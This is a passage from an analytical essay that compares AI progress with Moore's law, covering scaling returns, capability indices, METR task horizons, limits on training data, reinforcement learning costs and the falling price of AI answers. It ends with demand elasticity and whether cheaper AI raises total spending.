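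He considers Hoffmann's results worse still, because total loss falls more and more slowly as it nears its floor. That is true of total loss, but the floor comes from unpredictability in the text, which no model can remove. Halving the reducible error, the part above the floor, takes 50 to 90 times as much computation. That is a lot compared with what it takes to shrink a transistor, but far less than a million times as much.

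Ord also argues that better algorithms lower the whole cost curve without making it less steep. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, which counts against this as a general rule. But most of the other improvements they studied did behave as Ord describes.

His answer to the paradox is that a small fall in error may bring a large gain in usefulness. A company can then rationally keep spending despite poor technical returns, as long as it can afford the next increase. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives an example from image generation. With the same design and prompt, a small version of the Parti model could not spell words in its pictures, but the ability appeared somewhere between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters.

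More direct evidence came in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the losses of the company's models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is only 23 per cent. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

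OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so they are not comparable with the 1.94 in the table. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores cannot be compared directly either. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Ord suspects that the shape of its curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Other training methods improved over the same years, so the lower loss does not explain all of the gains in mathematics.

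Even so, the figures support Ord's answer better than his pessimism. They also show a weakness in scaling laws as a planning tool. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new ones between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Developers can use a scaling law to forecast the loss, which customers never see, whereas engineers could use Dennard's rules to predict a smaller transistor's speed and power use, which their customers cared about.

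### Training compute compared with capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more direct measure of what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind it, fits capability without any information about dates or compute, so the index does not assume a trend. Epoch estimates a capability c for each model, and a difficulty d and slope s for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

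1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model's predicted score on a benchmark is 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two examples of how much more capability a higher score requires. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

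Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year. This looks slow beside the fivefold yearly increase in training compute, and it seems to confirm that each additional gain takes several times more compute than the one before.

The index, however, is logarithmic. In the formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(s(c − d)), so each added point multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. Fourteen points multiply them about 19-fold on ARC-AGI and about threefold on WeirdML. Measured by odds, output has grown faster than training compute on ARC-AGI and more slowly on WeirdML. Moore's law is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the ECI's straight line does not by itself mean that AI progress is weaker than progress in chips.

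The same growth in compute does not always bring the same gain. Epoch AI finds that models without special training in reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5's 138 in February 2025. The faster trend began with OpenAI's o1 models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training, though larger initial training runs still help.

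OpenAI's loss figures fit this account. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, except in GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over those years the company improved its products mainly by training models to reason. The loss began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3, in 2026. The ratio of ECI points gained to growth in training compute is therefore not stable.

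On 4 November 2026 Epoch changed the statistical method behind the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The new method estimates a probability distribution for each score, which gives better-founded error margins. There is no sign that it altered the trend. Epoch's dashboard still showed 14 points a year when Epoch updated it the next day, although Epoch does not state whether it had recalculated the figure. The trend is stable partly by design, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The new method could therefore only move other models relative to those two.

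Saturated benchmarks threaten the reliability of the trend more than the choice of method does. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model to show that a score of 50 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while at 95 per cent the margin grows to about 4 points. Unless Epoch keeps adding harder tests, it will be difficult to distinguish a slowdown at the frontier from a lack of hard enough questions.

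### Whether task lengths show faster progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time human experts take. The tasks are mostly in software and machine learning. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

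When Epoch introduced the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, or grows about sevenfold a year. By that measure, capability has recently grown faster than training compute. The conversion is rough and may not hold for newer models, but it shows that whether returns look poor depends heavily on the unit of capability. An employer who wants to delegate a week of work cares more about task length than about index points.

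Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, doubt that the growth is exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

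That comparison favours the S-curve, because the S-curve has an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors on the horizon itself also depend mostly on the few newest models, whose horizons are by far the longest. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and say they aim only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

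Later models have exceeded the fitted curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so the curve should level off at a few hours. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The ECI's rise did not slow after June 2025 either. The index went from 150 for GPT-5 that August to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 ten months later.

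The paper's second argument has held up better. Ge and colleagues assume that capability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that if the curves start at evenly spaced times, the product at first grows exponentially. Its growth rate then drops each time a technology levels off, and growth stops once the last one has leveled off. Exponential progress can therefore continue only if new technologies keep arriving. In their fit to METR's data, ordinary language models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its inflection point in June 2026.

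OpenAI's loss figures fit the first part of that story, since its base models barely improved for most of 2023 to 2025. The steep fall in loss in 2026 does not fit, because a component that had apparently levelled off started to improve again. Similarly, when the gains from Moore's circuit cleverness ran out in the 1970s and those from Dennard scaling in the 2000s, chip engineers had other sources of growth to draw on, though the pace changed.

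### The stock of human text

Developers can order more chips, but the human writing available for training is limited to what people have produced. The last row of the table shows that, with the data fixed, even an infinitely large model would still have two-thirds of Chinchilla's reducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of text should therefore grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold, each year.

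Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch, have made the best-known estimate of how long the supply of training text will last. In 2022 they warned that high-quality text might run out before 2026. In 2024 they revised their estimate, putting the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to match this stock in size between 2026 and 2032.

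A rough calculation gives a similar date. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 1,350 times as many as GPT-4. If training computation grows fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it will reach that level by late 2027. The date would be earlier for a company that trains a smaller model on more text, as many do because small models are cheaper to run.

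The period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach the limit has begun, and no developer has reported reaching it. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the estimated stock. Developers of the leading closed models seldom disclose such figures. OpenAI attributes its lower losses in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a severe shortage of text would have made that progress harder. But OpenAI measured those losses on code, which models can write and computers can check, so the result may not apply to ordinary prose. The *International AI Safety Report* still lists data as a possible bottleneck before 2030.

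Hoffmann's formula suggests that training on the remaining text would reduce error substantially. Increasing Chinchilla's data to 300 trillion tokens would cut the error due to limited data from 0.163 to 0.036. After that, further gains would have to come from using the same text better or producing more text.

### Repeating and generating text

The simplest way to get more out of the stock of text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as an equal amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and those beyond about 16 added little. Repetition does not make Villalobos's dates any later, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for it.

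Models can also write training text. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when they trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, rare words and facts gradually disappeared until the text became nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this collapse does not occur if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it. Their result does not establish that a trillion generated tokens would improve a model as much as a trillion new human ones.

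Text written by AI models is probably usually less useful for training than text written by people. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article can present the same facts in other words, which may help the next model learn them, but it cannot discover facts that neither it nor the article contained. The exception is work that a computer can check. If a model writes a thousand programs and a test identifies the ten that run correctly, those ten contain information that the model did not reliably have before. Developers can therefore use computation to produce some of the training data they need in mathematics and programming.

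### How much reinforcement learning yields

Reinforcement learning is the main method for this. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The method requires problems and a way to check the answers, but no human solutions.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that a model can learn only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per unit of computation from reinforcement learning as from pre-training, the ordinary training on text. In pre-training, the model predicts every token, and late in training each token supplies at most about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which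 is at most one bit. On tasks that take a person over an hour, an attempt may run to a million tokens.

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit on average. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 when p is one half but only 0.08 when p is 1 or 99 per cent. Dwarkesh Patel stresses this second inefficiency in *bits per sample*. A model that almost always fails learns very little from another failure, so for much of training each attempt is both long and uninformative.

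These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord does not treat them as measurements. Developers can give credit for partial success. The bits also differ in value, since whether a program works matters much more than the exact wording of a careless online comment. And if reinforcement learning were less efficient than pre-training by a constant factor, it would need more computation to begin with, but each further gain would require no larger a proportional increase in computation than in pre-training. Returns diminish faster only if the inefficiency grows as training proceeds, which might well happen because developers keep moving to longer tasks.

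In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the gains from inference and reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. On a competition for mathematically gifted school students, using 100 times as much computation per answer (inference) raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much. Using other researchers' estimates of the trade-off between training and inference as well, Ord concludes that matching the gain from the 100-fold increase in pre-training between successive GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

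Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training at first, because developers had spent almost nothing on it. If it accounts for 1 per cent of a training budget, multiplying it by ten adds only about 9 per cent to the total. Once it accounts for half, as xAI suggested for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 GPUs, so a millionfold increase would require 200 billion.

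Ord's evidence comes mostly from one company and one kind of test, and he had to read some of it off charts with no numbers on the axis. In November 2025 he expected perhaps one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning that takes little compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) kept rising at the same pace through the first half of 2026, which is compatible with that forecast. But he had also written that pre-training had stalled, and OpenAI's pre-training losses have since started falling again.

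Ord also suspects that the new training makes models better at the tasks developers train them on, without the broad improvement that pre-training brings. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual games, but learning one game usually made them worse at another. If he is right, an index that gives heavy weight to mathematics and programming would overstate general progress. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is consistent with Ord's suspicion, but the models could have fallen short for other reasons.

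If Ord is also right about how much computation reinforcement learning takes, developers who want more capability from the same base model will increasingly need to let it generate more text before it answers. In his comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet with its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Longer chains of thought add to the cost of every answer, whereas a company pays for a training run only once.

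## Whether AI's unit costs fall as chips' did

A chip factory processes silicon in thin round slices called wafers and cuts each wafer into many chips. Transistors became cheaper mainly because manufacturers fitted more of them onto each wafer, while the cost of processing a wafer rose only slowly. Suppose each new generation doubles the number of working transistors on a wafer and raises its cost by 20 per cent. Each transistor then costs 1.2/2 = 0.6 times as much as before. With a new generation every two years, the cost per transistor falls by about 23 per cent a year.

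A transistor is a convenient unit because a new one does the same job as an old one. AI companies sell tokens, and a token from a strong model is usually worth more than one from a weak model, so token prices alone can mislead. An answer of a given quality is a better unit. Its price is roughly

price per answer = tokens per answer × (cost of a chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour) × markup

The markup is the ratio of the price to the running cost. Better chips and smaller models raise the number of tokens a chip can produce in an hour, and models that reason more concisely need fewer tokens per answer. Competition can lower the markup, which makes AI cheaper for buyers without any technical progress. The formula leaves out the cost of training, which companies have to recover through the markup.

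### The price of a fixed benchmark score

*The plunging price of thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price at each date of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess.

The model with the cheapest tokens does not always give the cheapest answers. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and writes 20,000 tokens per question costs 2 cents a question, while one that charges $5 per million but writes only 1,000 costs half a cent. Emberson and Roodman therefore compared models at different reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, and at different token budgets, which cap how much text it may use. A model on a small budget costs less but answers fewer questions correctly, so a single model can be the cheapest option at several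 scores. The cheapest options at each score form a cost frontier, and a new model moves the frontier only at scores it reaches for less than every earlier option.

The price of achieving a given score has fallen by an average of 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the breakdown below. A price that falls by a fraction q each quarter falls by a factor of 1/(1 − q)⁴ over a year.

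| | Fall per quarter | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five benchmarks | 47% | 13 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| A score that AI has only just reached | 66% | 75 |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

Their main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75 per cent for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the lower one is adjusted for guessing. With four choices per question, guessing would score 25 per cent on average, and 81.25 is three-quarters of the way from 25 to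 100.

A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13. Other estimates also vary widely with the choice of example. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in February 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, a little slower than Emberson and Roodman's average.

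### Why new capabilities get cheaper fastest

The quarterly fall in price slows from 66 to 32 per cent as a performance level gets older, regardless of the date. On these figures, in January 2026 the price of a level first reached in January 2024 would be falling by about a third a quarter, while the price of a level just reached would be falling by two-thirds. The GPQA example fits this pattern, because a 725-fold fall over six quarters is about 67 per cent a quarter. New levels keep appearing, so the average rate of decline across all levels need not slow.

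Some press reports missed this distinction. *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, presents the two percentages as evidence that the fall in costs is slowing. Tom's Hardware wrongly describes the fall as accelerating.

Even the slower rate is fast, since a fall of 32 per cent a quarter compounds to a 4.7-fold fall over a year. If the decline slowed steadily from the higher rate to the lower over two years, an answer that cost $1 at the start would cost about 0.3 cents at the end, and about 0.06 cents a year later.

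Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors match it and better technology lowers the cost. Another possible reason is that the first model to reach a level of capability is often large and general, and developers can then train a smaller one to imitate it. Both explanations imply each level brings these first large savings only once. The pattern is less regular than the averages suggest. It is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

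### How fair the comparison with computing is

Roodman and Bye report that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These multiples compare exponential rates, so computing took about six years to fall in price as much as AI does in one. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year between 1940 and 2001. In 1965 Moore forecast that a component would cost a tenth as much within five years, which implies nearly the same rate, a factor of 1.6 a year.

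Computing became roughly a hundred billion times cheaper over six decades, while the AI record covers only three years, in which prices fell 13-fold a year, or by a factor of about 2,200 in total. AI prices would have to keep falling at that rate for another seven years to match computing's total decline. Tom's Hardware points out that the AI series before 2023 is an extrapolation supported by outside research, and Roodman and Bye call the evidence for that part coarser. A short record from the early years of a market may also reflect savings that become harder to find later. But the computing series ends before Dennard scaling failed, so it leaves out the slower years that followed.

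The series also measure different things. Better algorithms make an AI answer cheaper, but the computing series counts only what hardware can do per dollar. Katja Grace found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware to progress in fields such as chess. Adding a contribution of that size would raise computing's rate from 1.5-fold a year to roughly 1.9-fold to 2.3-fold. The gap with AI would narrow but remain large, even for performance levels that are already two years old.

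The alternative is to compare hardware with hardware. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rises about 49 per cent a year, though unevenly, which is almost exactly the rate for computing before 2001. AI's hardware is therefore getting cheaper about as fast as computers did, not six times as fast. Part of that gain also comes from changes designers can make only once, such as using fewer bits per number.

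However, counting arithmetic operations may understate what newer chips add, because a chip that runs a model also has to fetch data from memory and exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, accounts for both. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include purchases of additional chips, so neither measures unit cost. But their ratio implies that a given amount of arithmetic capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the chips did not become correspondingly more expensive, hardware has recently contributed more to cheaper AI than operations per dollar suggest.

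### How much of the fall is technical progress

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used current and past prices for running benchmarks to find that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. To separate technical progress from falling markups, they looked at open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep markups low. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms make a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year.

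If chips improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, together they would cut the price of an answer 4.5-fold a year. This is close to the 4.7-fold rate that Emberson and Roodman found for performance levels that were two years old, by which time any early premium should have largely disappeared. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the studies cover different models and dates, but it suggests that ordinary technical progress could sustain a rate near 4.7-fold. Emberson and Roodman's average rate is 13-fold, so other causes would have to cut the price by a further factor of 2.9 each year.

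Falling margins could account for some of the fall in prices. In Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, the investor Gavin Baker describes a world in which two or three dominant laboratories earn margins of 90 per cent on inference. At that margin the price is ten times the running cost, and at 50 per cent it is twice. Competition that pushed margins from 90 to 50 per cent would therefore cut prices fivefold with no change in technology. In July 2026 Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released cheaper competing models within eight days. But margins can shrink only so far, so they cannot keep lowering prices for decades as smaller transistors did.

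Companies may also sell below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argues that investors subsidise AI's users, and that adding the companies' losses to the price would probably make the price curve much flatter. The effect depends on which losses one adds, because a company can profit on every answer and still lose money training its next model. The price of an answer can fall faster than its running cost only if the subsidy on inference grows or the markup shrinks. In the chip industry, Noyce sold early integrated circuits for less than they cost to make, and costs later fell to match the price.

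Some price cuts follow technical improvements. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that OpenAI lowered its prices as it published findings on how GPT-5.6 had made its own operation more efficient. Outsiders seldom see the running cost, so they cannot tell from a price cut how much of the saving the company passed on.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks is another possible source of error. A small model trained on questions much like those in a test may cheaply match an older model's score without matching its ability at anything else. Emberson and Roodman call this "benchmark-maxxing" and conclude, Hindustan Times reports, that it cannot explain the whole fall. A study of prices across the market suggests that the distortion could still be substantial.

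### Prices across the whole market

The cheapest way to reach a score shows what a careful buyer could pay. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how prices changed across the whole range of models on sale. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale that he estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, and fitted the equation

log price = α + β × capability + δ

in which δ takes a different value each month. The coefficient β is the extra price that more capable models command. If δ falls from one month to the next, a model of the same capability has become cheaper. Economists call this a hedonic index, and they have long used it for computers.

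From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main index of quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Over the same months, the posted prices of existing models fell by only 7 per cent a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose by about as much. The index fell entirely because new models offered more capability at similar prices. Microprocessors became cheaper in much the same way. Zhu cites work by David Byrne and colleagues, who found that official statistics understated the fall in chip prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the posted prices of older chips.

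The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given level of performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Tokens from models that reach a benchmark score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens of constant capability, across all models on sale | 1.7-fold |

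Zhu's rate is so much lower partly because most models are not the cheapest of their kind. But the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which he also tracked, still fell far more slowly than 13-fold. It fell by 37 per cent a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57 per cent for models above the top quarter's threshold. Some of the remaining gap could come from models that need fewer tokens per answer, since a price per token leaves that saving out. The rate also depends on the dates chosen. Half of the fall in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

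Zhu's results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the nine he could test behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if later models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one of his methods it shrank the yearly fall in price from 59 to 32 per cent. A benchmark can therefore rank models well and still exaggerate newer models' improvement, which would make their capability look cheaper than it is.

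Knowing the price per completed task would settle more of the disagreement. Zhu reported a result for it in August 2026 but withdrew it in November, because he could not tell from the data whether the price had risen or fallen. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and applied them to every earlier month. His data also cover just 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier over the same period, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

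Completed work may get cheaper much more slowly than benchmark answers. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article points out that real tasks also require retries and a person to approve the result. If each attempt costs a, checking it costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed, an acceptable result costs (a + c)/p on average. If an attempt costs $1, a check costs $10 and half of attempts succeed, the average is $22. Making attempts 13 times cheaper lowers it only to about $20. Raising the success rate to 90 per cent would lower it to about $12, even with attempts still at $1.

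### How the bill can rise while prices fall

Buyers often switch to better models instead of saving money on the old ones. Suppose a company pays $1 per task for the best model available. A year later, it can get the same quality for 8 cents, but the new best model costs $2 per task because it reasons for longer. If the company moves all its work to the new model, its bill doubles, even though the price of the original quality has fallen by 92%. If it uses the new model for a quarter of its tasks and the cheap one for the rest, it pays an average of 56 cents per task.

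Researchers who test frontier models can't switch to cheaper ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks on the best models stayed flat or rose even as the price of achieving a given score fell sharply. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI describes the same two trends in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when users spend more on running them, so finding out what a new model can do takes a larger budget.

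Spending on tokens shows a similar pattern. Silicon Data, a company that tracks AI prices, publishes an index of what users pay for tokens. *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the index nearly doubled after its launch in December 2025 and by early July had fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak in May. The index combines prices with usage, so it can rise when customers switch to more expensive models, even if no model's price goes up. Token prices themselves had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023.

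Chip buyers never faced this choice to the same degree. Once yields improved, a new generation of memory chips offered more storage per dollar, and customers could usually get more storage without paying more in total. Zhu finds a similar pattern in posted token prices, where new models tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. But using the frontier model costs more when it also needs many more tokens per answer.

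### Ord and Epoch on the cost of inference

Toby Ord expects this to happen because he thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly through longer chains of thought. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in a reply that the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). His evidence includes FrontierMath results, where a newer model can reach a similar score with much less output.

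The two claims are compatible because Ord describes what a capability costs when it first appears, and Denain describes what it costs later. In Ord's comparison of Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chains of thought were about 30 times as long. At Denain's rates, falling prices would offset a 30-fold increase in cost in about a year and a half to two years. But if developers lengthened the chains 30-fold every year, the best available answers would become three to six times more expensive each year, even as the price of any given capability kept falling.

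If a model uses twice as many tokens on a task that takes a person twice as long, its cost relative to human labour stays the same. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this ratio to test whether progress on longer tasks depended on higher spending. For each model, it estimated an affordable time horizon, the longest task the model has a better than even chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. With limits ranging from a quarter down to one thirty-second of that cost, the affordable horizon grew about as fast as the ordinary time horizon.

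Models complete few of the longest tasks, and the ones they complete are probably cheap. Redwood accepts this but replies that only successes extend the horizon, and in its data longer successes do not cost more relative to human labour. This is good evidence against the stronger version of Ord's worry, that recent progress on long tasks has come from spending ever closer to what a person would cost. It is weaker evidence about work that needs expensive checking, or about abilities that appear only when a model reasons for very long.

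Ord's distinction between training and inference still matters for those abilities. A developer can spread the cost of a training run over every customer, so a better model need not cost much more per answer if enough people use it. An extra hour of inference on one person's problem helps only that person, unless others have the same problem. How widely a new capability is used therefore depends at first on how many buyers will pay its initial price, and later on how many more will buy as the price falls.

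## Whether cheaper AI brings enough new demand

Cheaper transistors kept the chip industry growing only because buyers spent more in total. Transistors were worth buying for military equipment and large computers when they cost a dollar each, and as the price fell to a fraction of a cent, they became worth putting into calculators, cars and telephones. Revenue from the new uses paid for the next factories, which made transistors cheaper again. By Moore's figures, revenue grew 80-fold over 35 years, doubling about every five and a half years. The cost of a factory doubled about every four years, so revenue could not keep paying for the same number of new factories.

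AI prices are falling much faster than chip prices did. For the same loop to work, buyers have to increase their use so much that revenue rises fast enough to pay for the next models.

### How elastic demand has to be

A simple demand curve gives the exact condition:

Q = A × p^(−ε)

Demand can be written as Q = A × p^(−ε), where Q is the quantity bought, p is the price and ε is the price elasticity of demand. A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are and how many people have learned to use them. Total spending is price times quantity, or A × p^(1 − ε). If A stays the same, spending rises as the price falls only when ε is above one.

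The table applies this to a 13-fold fall in price, the yearly average that Emberson and Roodman found for a fixed benchmark score.

| ε | Quantity grows | Spending changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8-fold | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 17-fold | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | 3.6 |
| 1.9 | 131-fold | 10 |

An elasticity barely above one would therefore help little. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while AI chips deliver about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so the cost of computing for the largest training runs grows about 3.4-fold a year. For lower prices alone to raise revenue that fast, the elasticity would have to be about 1.5, or above 3 if prices fell only 1.7-fold a year, as in Zhu's index of the whole market.

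The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar loop for coal in 1865. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) recounts that James Watt's more efficient steam engine increased England's coal consumption, because it made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it. In AI, the Jevons effect would mean that more efficient models increase the total computation and electricity that AI uses. If an answer takes a thirteenth of the computation and its price falls in proportion, total computation rises only if people ask for more than 13 times as many answers, which again requires an elasticity above one.

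A surge in use after a price cut therefore doesn't prove a Jevons effect. *Photons = Tokens* describes an explosion of demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the usual running cost. To outweigh the saving, the lower price would have had to increase use more than tenfold.

### Why fast revenue growth does not settle it

AI companies' revenue is growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, according to company figures collected in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). But Anthropic also released better models in those months, and a better model raises A in the formula because people buy more of it at any given price.

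The same revenue growth is consistent with different values of ε, the price elasticity of demand. Suppose that spending on AI rises tenfold in a year while the price of a given quality falls 13-fold. If nothing else changed, ε is 1.9. If better models and wider awareness would have raised demand eightfold even at the old prices, ε is only about 1.1. If they would have raised it twentyfold, ε is about 0.7, and revenue would have grown more without the price cuts.

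The prices developers pay suggest that quality has mattered a great deal. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single interface. Throughout 2025, the average price paid there stayed near $1 per million tokens for text that developers sent to models, and between about $2 and $4 for text that models wrote. Use still grew rapidly, and developers mostly got better models for the same price per token.

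### What the direct estimates measure

The ideal experiment would vary the price of all AI at random and measure how total use changes. Nobody has run it, so researchers have looked for natural differences in price, mostly on OpenRouter.
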